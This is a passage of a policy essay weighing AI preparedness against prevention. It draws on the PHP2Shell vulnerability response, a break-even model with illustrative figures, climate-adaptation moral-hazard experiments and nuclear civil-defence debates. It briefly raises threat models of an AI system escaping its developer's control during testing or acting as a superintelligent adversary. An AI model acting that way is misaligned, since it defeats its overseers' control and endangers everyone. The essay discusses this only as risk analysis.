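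Kapoor and Narayanan think preparedness can often reduce harm. They estimate that nonproliferation, or keeping a dangerous capability in few hands, delays its spread by a few months at most, so the urgent question is what defenders do in that time. They point to the early internet, when worms that spread from machine to machine caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, automating their testing and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same effort for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which mostly can't defend themselves now. One of their proposals is AI-assisted red-teaming, in which a friendly team uses AI to attack an organisation's systems and reports what it finds.

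Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will change the economy slowly, because firms must build products and reorganise work before a new capability has much effect. They concede that this delay gives no protection against attackers, who don't need to reorganise anything. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same capability, and on how defenders respond. In software, defenders have an advantage because they have deeper access to their own systems than intruders do.

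The essay's case is harder to make for biology, where the attacker may have the easier job. Its answer relies on the obstacles an attacker still faces, rather than on defenders having an equivalent tool. Someone with a model's instructions must still buy materials, get access to specialised equipment and have the practical skill that written instructions leave out. Governments can intervene at each of these points. They can require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, track who has access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps. These measures would also be useful against a pathogen that had nothing to do with AI. They would be less useful if AI systems came to supply the practical skill as well, and the essay doesn't discuss how long that barrier will last.

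Although they generally oppose restriction, they say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time.

### Where they talk past each other and where they don't

Krueger's survey answer doesn't mention hackers or pathogens, while Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is about people misusing AI and doesn't discuss a system that acts against everyone. Someone could accept most of both. A ban on more powerful systems would leave today's models available to criminals, so the world would still need the hospital red teams. Excellent hospital security, though, would barely reduce the world's exposure to a superintelligent adversary.

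The underlying disagreement is about whether such an adversary is possible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent and reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI suddenly surpasses human ability. They recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They also argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They think AI's likely harms are those that earlier technologies brought, such as inequality.

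That essay presents its scenario as the median outcome and puts no probabilities on the alternatives. A reader can accept that median and still want protection from the worst few percent of outcomes, just as a homeowner who expects no fire buys insurance. The essay's reassurance also depends on the view that risks arise mainly from deployment, which is slow. But a model that escaped its developer's control during testing could cause harm before anyone deployed it.

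Krueger's short answer also has gaps. He gives no argument there for the five-year forecast or his odds of extinction, and refers readers to other sources, including the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He gives readers who find those sources unconvincing no other reason to put a ban ahead of everything else.

They would also disagree about what happens if a ban fails. Kapoor and Narayanan, who think a ban would be brittle, expect greater damage "when the dam eventually breaks". This is a good objection if the damage would come from cyberattacks, because a society that has practised responding to them recovers sooner. But if the ban's failure would kill everyone, practice doesn't help, and each extra year the ban holds is a gain. So the objection is strongest against people who want restriction as their main defence against misuse, and much weaker against Krueger.

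### A recoverable harm: the PHP flaws

The emergency repair of PHP in October 2026 is a useful test of the resilience argument, because the flaws were serious and AI helped to expose them. PHP is a free programming language used by some 70% of websites. On October 21 its maintainers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that under certain conditions let an attacker run code on a server without a password. In one of them, when a request ran out of memory partway through certain operations, PHP sometimes kept the incomplete data and later used it as if it were complete.

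According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024. Nobody had found a practical way to exploit it, every proposed fix had a serious drawback, and the small security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". In July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On August 11 Calif reported that an attacker could exploit the problem remotely, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day.

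For the next ten weeks the people who knew about the flaws mostly kept quiet while developers worked on a fix. They wanted to get it to the companies that run the most servers before attackers learned what to look for (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). On October 20 the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack working (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The foundation brought the release forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline until they could apply the fix, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that banks in Japan had gone offline too.

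Attacks began at once, and a few had begun earlier. Amazon saw attempts dating back to October 17, according to Greig (2026) in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Somebody had therefore either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, though German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet succeeded. On October 26 there was still no widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoy servers he had set up to favour the attacker.

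Reports from the last days of October were somewhat worse. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described at least six successful exploitations seen by the security firm GreyNoise, and a campaign against 24 firewalls that another firm, Dream, attributed to a Chinese group. Dream believed the intruders had reached a network affiliated with the US government, taken passwords and private keys, and probably still had access. On October 30, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had not compromised any site running WordPress, the popular website software written in PHP.

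Preparedness was part of the reason for this, but so was luck. Whittaker thinks that the secrecy worked and that the flaws were also hard to exploit, and he warns that the next ones may not be. The unpatched machines support his second point. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get the fix, and Arghire put the number of exposed installations that the flaws might affect at more than 22 million. If fast patching had been the main protection, attackers should have been breaking into unpatched machines in large numbers by the end of October. They weren't, so the difficulty of the attack probably provided much of the protection.

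Defenders have far less time when a flaw is easier to exploit. On July 17, 2026, WordPress released an emergency fix for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site with a single anonymous request. Attackers were exploiting it about 90 minutes later, according to *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) by UT Austin RSOC, a university security operations centre.

By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The question is hard to answer because a quiet month can follow either a successful response or an exaggerated threat. Nobody observed what would have happened in October if the websites had stayed up and the hosts had received no early fix.

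Even so, people can mostly repair this kind of harm. Administrators can install a fix, replace a compromised machine and change the passwords. They can't take back stolen files, so "recoverable" here means that the institution survives and works again. Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly cite the case, since defenders using AI found the flaw and fixed it without anyone restricting a model. But they would have to add that PHP's maintainers had the first clues two years earlier and let the work stall. The ten weeks of secrecy were also a small, temporary form of nonproliferation, which helped because defenders used the time. None of this bears on Krueger's argument, because people would still have been alive to repair the damage from even the worst version of PHP2Shell.

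### A break-even calculation

The earlier calculation with *p* and *q* assumed that prevention was already in place and showed how much preparedness could weaken it. Usually prevention is still only a proposal, so the calculation below allows for that. All its figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a catastrophe has a 20% chance without a preventive measure and a 5% chance with it, and that governments have a 30% chance of adopting the measure. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.20, which comes to 0.155 of a catastrophe. Now add a preparedness programme that removes a share *r* of whatever loss remains, but lowers the measure's chance of adoption by *d*. Each percentage point of *d* adds 0.0015 to the expected loss, because adoption is worth 15 points of risk. The new expected loss is (1 − *r*) × (0.155 + 0.15*d*), and preparedness helps if this is below 0.155. Rearranging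 gives the break-even condition:

*d* < (*r* × 0.155) ÷ ((1 − *r*) × 0.15)

| Share of the loss that preparedness removes (*r*) | Preparedness still helps if prevention's chance of adoption falls by less than |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 2 points |
| 5% | about 5 points |
| 10% | about 11 points |
| 20% | about 26 points |
| 30% | any amount, including all 30 points |

With *r* at 30%, a guess that might suit a wave of attacks on servers, preparedness helps even if it eliminates prevention's chances, because the expected loss would be 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.14, which is below 0.155. The same is true of any *r* above 22.5%. With *r* at 2%, a guess that might suit extinction, the programme becomes harmful if prevention's chances fall by a little over two points, so critics would need to show only a small crowding-out effect. Only evidence about how people respond can show how large that effect is.

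The overall level of danger does not affect the limits, because doubling both risks, to 40% and 10%, doubles the top and bottom of the fraction. So two people can disagree widely about the danger and still agree on whether a programme is worth what it takes away from prevention, provided they agree on *r*, on prevention's chances of success and on the proportion of the risk that prevention would remove.

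Preparedness can do more harm by crowding out prevention when prevention is more likely to succeed. If governments were 60% likely to adopt the measure, the expected loss would be 0.11. A programme that removes 30% of that loss would do net harm if it lowered the chance of adoption by more than about 31 percentage points. Anyone who gives prevention no chance will conclude that preparedness does no harm, since there is nothing to crowd out. A cost-benefit analysis can assume inevitability in this way without saying so. A funder should therefore ask what chance the analysis gives to prevention, and why.

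Preparedness might make prevention more likely, a possibility the model leaves out. A drill, for example, could convince officials that no response would work in time. Suppose a programme removes just 2% of the loss directly but raises the chance that prevention is adopted by five percentage points. The expected loss falls from 0.155 to about 0.145, mostly because prevention is more likely. Prevention can also help preparedness, because a measure that delays a dangerous capability gives defenders longer to get ready and so raises *r*.

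The model also counts only catastrophes. The restrictions that worry Kapoor and Narayanan have drawbacks even when they work, and better disease monitoring has benefits even in years when nothing goes wrong. Including either would favour preparedness. The model assumes that adoption happens once and is permanent, although a ban could lapse.

The most serious omission is that one programme usually faces several harms at once. Suppose, again for illustration, that a recoverable disaster and extinction are equally likely, that prevention cuts both risks in the same proportion, and that preparedness removes 30% of the loss from the disaster and none of the loss from extinction. If the two losses count equally, the combined *r* is 15%, and the programme can weaken prevention by about 18 points before it does more harm than good. If extinction counts as ten times worse, *r* falls to under 3% and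 that limit falls to about three points. Many people would say extinction is far more than ten times worse.

An engineered pandemic fits neither category well. Most people would probably survive, and governments could rebuild, but millions might die before a vaccine arrived, and a severe enough pathogen might leave too few people to keep hospitals and food supplies running. Screening DNA orders reduces the chance of an outbreak of any size, while stockpiled masks help more in a moderate outbreak than in the worst ones. A single figure for how much "AI risk" a proposal would remove is an average over these cases, and the weight given to each case may matter more than the figure.

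## Look for evidence that preparedness weakens support for prevention

The break-even calculation needs an estimate of how much preparedness crowds out prevention, and nobody appears to have made one for AI. The nearest evidence comes from climate policy, where campaigners had the same dispute from the early 1990s and researchers later ran experiments on it. Climate specialists call prevention "mitigation", which mostly means cutting greenhouse-gas emissions. They use "adaptation" for anything that limits the damage from a changing climate, such as sea walls and heatwave plans, so it covers much of what AI planners call preparedness.

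### The taboo on adaptation

In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), published shortly before he became US vice-president, Al Gore asked whether people trusted their own adaptability so much that they would risk the entire global ecological system. He called this trust "a kind of laziness, an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". Many environmentalists agreed. "People thought that adaptation meant giving up on mitigation efforts," Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute recalled in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation*.

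The American policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. reprinted Gore's words in *Breaking the Global Warming Gridlock* (2025), after attacking this taboo for 25 years. He and Daniel Sarewitz began in 2000 with an essay in The Atlantic about Hurricane Mitch, which killed more than 10,000 people in Central America in 1998. Days after the storm, many people at a United Nations climate conference cited it as a warning about emissions. Pielke and Sarewitz blamed poverty, poor land use and weak emergency planning, which emission cuts would not change.

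In *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a 2007 commentary in Nature, Pielke, Prins and colleagues argued that the taboo could not last. Past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable, and cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate. Damage was rising anyway, because more people were living on exposed coasts and in dry regions. The countries that expected to suffer most were also asking for help with resilience. In the Philippines, officials had begun to worry about a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year while ignoring groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more.

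Pielke and colleagues also objected that the UN climate convention treated adaptation as a cost of failed mitigation. Under the convention's Kyoto Protocol, rich countries paid voluntarily, and only for adapting to the extra damage from human-caused warming. They could in principle avoid even those payments by cutting emissions. A poor country that flooded for other reasons got nothing from this arrangement. Pielke and colleagues shared Gore's premise that political attention is limited, but while he feared that adaptation would crowd out mitigation, they thought the reverse had already happened.

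In September 2008 Gore told The Economist that he "used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Pielke, who quoted the interview in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (2008), welcomed the change but warned that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as governments saw it as a burden brought on by failing to cut emissions. Gore gave a good reason to adapt even if adaptation does subtract something from prevention, but no evidence about whether it does.

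The argument that ended the taboo on climate adaptation was partly that some climate change was inevitable, which was true because nobody could undo past emissions. In AI, the same argument applies only to capabilities that have already spread.

### Experiments in which people could support both

Hearing about adaptation could reassure people or alarm them. Psychologists call the reassuring effect "risk compensation", as when motorists drive less carefully after seat belts become compulsory. The alarming effect is "risk salience". A plan for a sea wall makes the flood seem real and close, so people become keener to prevent it. Some defenders of AI preparedness hope their drills will have this effect.

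Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) tested both ideas in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, using a news article about an irrigation technology. Some participants read that it improved efficiency, others that it cut emissions, and others that it made farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read the other two, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment didn't reproduce this result. Neither experiment showed the fall in support that Gore had feared.

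In the summer of 2014, researchers in Britain gave each of 800 people, broadly representative of the public, one of four short texts. Each text described either cutting emissions or adapting to climate change, as a task for either individuals or government. The researchers then measured six attitudes, including "moral hazard", the extent to which people cared less about cutting emissions if the government took steps to adapt. Average scores on all six were similar across the four texts.

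Participants who had worried least about climate change beforehand believed in it more firmly, and were more willing to act, if they had read about adaptation rather than mitigation. The most worried tended to respond more strongly to mitigation. These differences were small compared with the effect of how worried people already were. Everyone read about one response or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either text raised or lowered support compared with reading nothing.

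In 2018 political scientists described in The Conversation a survey of 2,000 people about a higher gasoline tax. Each participant read a version of a short newspaper-style article. One version warned only that doing too little could bring an "environmental catastrophe". The others mentioned what warming would cost households, such as higher food prices or an extra $500 a year for electricity. Mentioning these costs modestly increased support for the tax, and the $500 figure increased it more. But the articles presented adaptation as an expense, while critics of AI preparedness worry more that people will be reassured by hearing that the government has a plan.

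The results from Norway are more encouraging for defenders of preparedness. Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 vegetable and potato farmers in early 2023. Some watched a 90-second animation about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One version presented cover crops as a way to make the viewer's farm more resilient, and another as a way to reduce agriculture's contribution to climate change. A control group saw no video.

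Support for the national agreement to cut farm emissions was 75% among those who watched the adaptation version, compared with 66% among those who watched the mitigation version and 54% in the control group. On the seven-point scale behind these percentages, support averaged 4.92 in the adaptation group and 4.47 in the control group. The adaptation video also made farmers more concerned about local effects of climate change, as the salience idea predicts.

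The rise came mainly from farmers who already leaned towards the policy, and only 369 of the 513 gave complete answers on it. Byfuglien and colleagues also checked official records of who applied for a cover-crop subsidy that autumn. About half of the farmers had said they intended to, but only 16% did, and neither video made any difference. Cover crops are also an unusually favourable example because they store carbon as well as protecting the farm, so a video recommending them promotes some mitigation however the narrator describes them. Some AI preparedness measures, such as hospital generators, do nothing to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

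Byfuglien and colleagues also review earlier work. Evans and colleagues found in 2014 that people who answered questions about local sea-level rise and ways of adapting to it became more willing to reduce emissions. In two of five experiments across four countries, Urban and colleagues found that thinking about adaptation first improved attitudes to mitigation. Thinking about mitigation first had no effect on attitudes to adaptation, which is some evidence against Pielke's complaint that mitigation crowds out adaptation, at least among the public.

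### A more tempting backup plan

Sea walls may be too mundane to weaken anyone's support for cutting emissions. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with particles in the stratosphere. It is a harder test because it can look like a cheap, quick substitute for cutting emissions, though it would leave the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and bring risks of its own.

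In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried to fix weaknesses in earlier studies, which had conflicting results. In some of those studies, participants could guess what the researchers were interested in, or reported only what they would do in hypothetical situations. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo registered their plan in advance and advertised their US study as one about current topics. Each participant read a text about abortion, one about gene editing, and a third about solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or racism, depending on their group.

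Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions on the texts, and could give the money to a climate charity, one of two other charities, or nobody. They could also click on real petitions, including one on climate change, and gave their views on a carbon tax and their own emissions. After exclusions for failed attention or comprehension checks, 2,284 participants remained.

| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about emission cuts | Read about solar geoengineering | The geoengineering text's effect, up or down, is smaller than |
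|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 5 percentage points |
| Average gift to it, out of 30 pence | 3.16 | 3.32 | 3.40 | 1.3 pence |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 6 percentage points |
| Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 | 0.21 points |
| Intention to cut own emissions, from 1 to 5 | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 0.20 points |

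None of the differences between the geoengineering group and the group that read about racism was statistically significant. A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which show whether the data are precise enough to rule out an effect above a chosen size. The last column of the table gives the sizes they could rule out.

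They interpret this as strong evidence that there is no meaningful moral hazard, which seems a little generous. Only about 15% of participants gave to the climate charity, so a fall of almost five percentage points would mean losing nearly a third of the donors. Support for the carbon tax was also slightly lower in the geoengineering group, though chance could easily produce a gap that size. The study makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a fall of two or three points, which matters when preparedness removes very little of the loss.

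Other researchers have found effects in both directions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite a US study by Raimi and colleagues in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for mitigation, though the size of the drop depended on how geoengineering was described. In other studies, reading about it raised support for a carbon tax or made Germans more willing to pay for mitigation.

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner showed about 340,000 Facebook users an ad for a large US environmental group, then counted how many liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. In the first of three experiments, an ad that presented solar geoengineering as part of a "sensible" or "rational" climate policy drew about as many likes as an equivalent ad about clean technology.

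The exception was a deliberately extreme pair of ads, which Merk and Wagner called "madmen". One said that Big Oil was still making excuses against climate action, and the other called solar geoengineering Big Oil's latest excuse. Among people interested in the environment, the ad that mentioned geoengineering got 0.74 percentage points fewer likes from liberals and 0.61 points more from conservatives. Merk and Wagner think the gap came mostly from the ad without geoengineering, which pleased liberals and put conservatives off. If so, people were reacting more to the attack on Big Oil than to geoengineering.

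The newsletter experiment is less reassuring than the paper's abstract suggests. Of the liberals who saw an ad only about cutting emissions, 2.06% signed up. The rate was 0.89% for an ad that asked for help with the same work but first explained solar geoengineering and included a warning not to be distracted by it. Ads about removing carbon dioxide from the air also did worse, among both liberals and moderates. In the body of the paper, Merk and Wagner say that the messages crowded out engagement with climate action in this experiment.

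Yet when they used nearly the same ads to collect likes, the one that mentioned solar geoengineering as a distraction did slightly better with liberals and clearly better with moderates. Perhaps the longer text put off people who would otherwise have typed in an email address. Whatever the reason, campaigners who warn people not to be distracted by a backup plan may lose some of their audience by mentioning the plan.

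In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022), 120 students played a game for real money in groups of three. In each round, a player received 100 units and could invest some in protecting the group from a coming disaster. Everyone benefited from each investment, so players were tempted to let the others pay. After five rounds, some students could also use solar geoengineering, free of charge, once they had seen how much their group had invested. It only partly protected them, and the highest level that any member chose applied to all three, although they wanted different amounts.

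In the first five rounds, before geoengineering became an option, the two sets of students invested about 48 units each. Over the next ten, those with the option invested 41.0 units on average and those without it 32.6. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players with the option invested more to reduce the need for geoengineering, because the member who wanted the most could impose too much on the others. Groups used about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them.

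This explanation only works if the backup plan can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. A government's emergency power to shut down data centres might work similarly, because companies that feared a shutdown would have a reason to prevent the emergency. Spare transformers don't threaten anyone, so we can infer little about them from the result.

### When one has to come out of the other

Most of these experiments let people support mitigation as much as they liked without giving up any adaptation. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024), in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, made participants trade one off against the other. In November 2023 they gave 2,182 people in Germany 10 euros each to divide between projects that reduce emissions and projects that help Germany adapt. Participants couldn't keep any of the money, and the researchers paid out a randomly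 chosen tenth of the decisions.

All participants read the same descriptions of mitigation and adaptation. Most then read a text describing either a slight or a severe increase in heatwaves, floods and droughts, either in Germany this decade or worldwide by the end of the century. One small group read nothing about these risks.

| Text about future risks | Average given to mitigation, out of 10 euros |
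|---|---|
| Slight increase, Germany, this decade | 5.77 |
| Severe increase, Germany, this decade | 5.33 |
| Slight increase, worldwide, by 2100 | 5.51 |
| Severe increase, worldwide, by 2100 | 5.87 |
| None | 5.30 |

Describing the near-term risks to Germany as severe rather than slight moved about 0.4 euros from mitigation to adaptation. Describing the worldwide, long-term risks as severe moved almost as much from adaptation to mitigation. Older participants accounted for most of the first effect, and younger participants for most of the second. Heckenhahn and colleagues conclude that campaigners who stress immediate local damage, as climate communication often does, may be pushing people from mitigation towards adaptation.

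This is the best evidence for crowding out among these studies, but the bottom row weakens it. People who read about severe risks to Germany gave almost exactly as much to mitigation as people who read nothing about risks. It seems that the mild text raised giving to mitigation and the severe one didn't. The group that read nothing about risks had only 188 people, so the comparison is imprecise. The texts also described dangers, not plans, so the experiment shows how people divide money when a danger seems close, which is a little different from how they react to news of a plan.

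The forced choice also makes it impossible to tell a fall in support for mitigation from a larger rise in support for adaptation. Suppose someone would willingly give 4 euros to mitigation and 3 to adaptation, and an alarming text raises both amounts to 5. Support for mitigation has risen by a quarter. But if this person must divide exactly 10 euros in the same proportions, the share for mitigation falls from 5.7 euros to 5, which looks like crowding out. Heckenhahn and colleagues acknowledge that absolute support for mitigation could have risen even as its share fell.

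Experiments without a forced choice can also miss the limits of real budgets. A voter can favour both a treaty and better hospital generators, but a campaign group with six staff has to choose which to work on, and a legislature has only so many sitting days. For these decisions the 10 euros may be the better model, though a frightening enough danger can also persuade people to enlarge the budget.

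### What carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people an AI preparedness plan and then measures their support for limits on AI developers. Anyone who says confidently that talk of AI preparedness does or doesn't weaken prevention is relying on evidence from other fields or on intuition.

The climate results count against the simplest version of the objection, that people lose interest in prevention when they hear about a backup plan. Researchers have tested many messages in several countries and have mostly not found this effect. There is no obvious reason why AI should be completely different, so a reasonable starting guess is that a single message about AI preparedness has a small effect on the average member of the public. The direction of that effect is harder to guess, because the evidence that preparedness talk strengthens support for prevention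 is also patchy, and some of it disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment.

The experiments also didn't set out to compare messages that call disaster avoidable with messages that call it inevitable, which is the distinction at the centre of the AI dispute. The German texts, for example, said throughout that floods and droughts "could" increase. So hearing that catastrophe is certain might weaken support for prevention even if hearing about adaptation doesn't.

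Opinions about AI may also be easier to change. Most participants in the climate studies had heard about global warming for years, and in Britain their existing level of worry affected their answers far more than anything the researchers showed them. Fewer people have a settled view about an AI system escaping its developer's control, so the first thing they hear about it could have a larger effect, either raising or lowering their support for prevention. Participants also read the texts once, for a few minutes, whereas governments and companies may talk about AI resilience for years.

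The German result has a closer parallel in AI than the others do. Participants chose between a slow, worldwide remedy and a quick, national one, which is roughly the choice between Krueger's treaty and a stock of spare transformers. If people respond to AI the same way, warnings about attacks on local hospitals next year would shift support towards preparedness, and warnings about humanity's long-term future would shift it towards a treaty. An organisation that wanted a treaty would then have reason to choose carefully which danger to emphasise. This is a guess, and the effect in Germany was small.

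The biggest gap is that nearly all these studies measured the public, while AI companies and governments make the decisions about prevention. Legislators might behave differently from voters, or misjudge them. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate game in which some players acted as citizens and others as policymakers (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022, *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*). The citizens didn't slacken when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers to some extent expected them to. Similarly, a minister who assumes that voters will stop worrying once a response plan exists might drop a difficult bill on AI developers that voters would still have wanted.

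Merk and Wagner similarly say that neither their own trial results nor anyone else's are a good guide to whether crowding out will happen in real policy debates. They say it may depend more on vested interests and on what policymakers think the public believes.

Companies might respond to the defences themselves, whatever anyone thinks about prevention. Pielke, an advocate of adaptation, conceded a form of moral hazard in a discussion below his post about Gore. He said one reason not to build New Orleans's flood defences as strong as they could be was that they would encourage more development in a vulnerable place. Builders can respond to a levee because it makes the land safer to build on, without changing their minds about emissions.

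An AI company could reason like the builders. If hospitals and power grids become better at resisting attacks, the company can argue that releasing a more capable model is now acceptable, and it may be right. The framework for downloadable models that ties release to society's resilience makes this reasoning a formal rule. Riskier releases would then offset some of the safety gained from better defences, even if public support for limits on developers never fell. A survey of voters would not detect this, so the evidence would have to come from what companies cite when they release a model or lobby against a restriction.

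## Compare the disputes over nuclear civil defence and pandemics

The climate experiments measured how members of the public reacted to a few minutes of reading. They can't show what a hospital board, city council or legislature does when a government asks it to prepare for a disaster, but two long-running disputes give some evidence. In the early 1980s, doctors and local councils in the United States and Britain refused to help plan for nuclear war, arguing that such plans made war more acceptable. In pandemic policy, hardly anyone objects to preparedness itself, but critics complain that governments pay for it and neglect prevention.

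### Leave town or stay under the table

Civil defence means protecting civilians from the effects of war. From the mid-1970s the main American plan was "crisis relocation", moving people out of likely target areas before an attack. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, described the plan in *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984). The Federal Emergency Management Agency had identified about 400 areas at high risk because they contained missile bases, large cities or important industries. Some 145 million people, two-thirds of the population, lived in them. During a crisis, the president and the state governors would tell these people to travel to safer "host areas" and shelter there from fallout, the radioactive dust that falls after a nuclear explosion.

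FEMA assumed it would have three to seven days for the evacuation. Its planners reasoned that Soviet leaders would want to empty their own cities before attacking, which would take about a week and be visible. FEMA estimated that up to 80% of Americans could survive the initial attack if the evacuation worked, compared with about 40% under existing arrangements. Survival after that would depend on food, water, medical supplies and protection from fallout.

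The journalist Ed Zuckerman (1982), in *The Last Picture Show*, described what this meant in practice. In Plattsburgh, New York, near an air force base, the telephone directory carried instructions for residents south of the Saranac River to drive to the town of Dannemora and report to a school there. They had to leave their pets behind but were encouraged to bring tools, credit cards and their wills. A draft plan for New York City staggered departures by ZIP code and licence plate, or by date of birth for people without cars. FEMA had also written press releases for either outcome of the crisis, one inviting people to go home and the other announcing war.

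Britain was too small to evacuate whole cities, so its government planned to tell people to stay at home. The historian E. P. Thompson (1980), in *Protest and Survive*, summarised the official booklet, *Protect and Survive*. Each household would build a refuge on the ground floor or in the cellar from old doors and planks, and cover it with sandbags, books and heavy furniture. The family would then stay inside with 14 days' food and water, a radio, a portable latrine and a tin-opener. The government meant to distribute the booklet only three or four days before an expected attack. When its contents became known early in 1980, a Conservative member of the European Parliament complained that releasing the details would cause needless panic.

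### The argument that plans make war acceptable

British campaigners had been attacking civil defence for years on grounds that critics of AI preparedness would recognise. *A Battleground of Facts* (Douthwaite, 2025) quotes a 1963 pamphlet in which the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) made the crowding-out argument, condemning anything that weakened the country's determination to prevent a nuclear war and saying that civil defence did so.

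Thompson was making a different argument, in reply to a letter in The Times from Michael Howard, professor of the history of war at Oxford. NATO had just decided to base about 160 American cruise missiles in Britain, and Howard thought this made Soviet strikes on the country "highly possible". He wrote that limited strikes might cause so much political turmoil that Britain could not credibly threaten to strike back. He therefore argued that a civil defence programme protecting a substantial part of the population would strengthen deterrence, and that the government should give it the widest possible publicity.

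Thompson concluded that the purpose of Howard's shelters was to keep survivors calm long enough for a second, much larger exchange. Deterrence had rested on the belief that nuclear war was unthinkable, and he objected that planning to survive one encouraged people, without their noticing, to think that it might happen and might even end in victory. Howard had called the results of a Soviet strike "disagreeable consequences", and Thompson thought this sort of language accustomed people to mass death. He wrote that such language encourages resignation and "beckons on the event".

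This is a bolder claim than crowding out, because it implies that preparing makes the disaster more likely. That would most plausibly happen through leaders rather than the public, since a government that expects its people to survive may take greater risks. Thompson relied mainly on a close reading of official language, and he didn't show that this language had changed what most people believed. He thought general nuclear war was probable and becoming more so, but he was reluctant to accept that it was inevitable, and he concluded that protest was "the only realistic form of civil defence". Krueger combines a similar forecast about AI with a similar call to act.

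American doctors focused on whether the plans could work. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), a group opposed to nuclear arms, held a symposium at Harvard in February 1980 on the medical effects of nuclear war. According to Webbe's *Physicians chart A-war's horrors*, the group told the American and Soviet leaders that it was alarmed by a political climate in which nuclear war increasingly looked like a "rational" possibility. In one of its publications, PSR said no civil defence was effective, because blast, heat and radiation would kill people in shelters and fallout would reach those who had left the cities.

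The American College of Physicians' *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War* (1982) estimated that a one-megaton weapon exploded over central Detroit would kill 250,000 people and injure 500,000. No more than 5,000 of the area's 18,000 hospital beds would escape serious damage, enough for about 1% of the injured. The paper also described a 22-year-old with burns over 85% of his body who received 281 units of plasma and six operations and died on the 33rd day. A nuclear explosion would produce tens of thousands of burn cases like his.

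The college supported preparedness for some disasters. In the same paper it urged doctors to train for accidents at nuclear power plants, because they had been unable to answer their patients' questions after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It decided case by case whether a medical response could cope, and for nuclear war it called prevention "the only reasonable medical response". Its Detroit example doesn't quite support that conclusion, because after a single explosion hospitals in other states could take many of the injured, so planning would still help. The college's argument is much stronger for an attack on many cities at once.

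Some strategists worried that civil defence would undermine deterrence by protecting people too well. Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because neither could survive the retaliation. If one country protects its people, its rival may suspect that it is preparing to strike first. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* defended shelters but set out this objection fairly. The objection could hold even if shelters were useless, as PSR believed, so long as leaders thought they worked.

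FEMA itself worried about alarming a rival. It had a film, *Protection in the Nuclear Age*, ready for television stations to show in a crisis. Zuckerman reported that the agency preferred local stations to broadcast it, because a national broadcast at the federal government's request might look like preparation for war and make the crisis worse.

### The case for shelters

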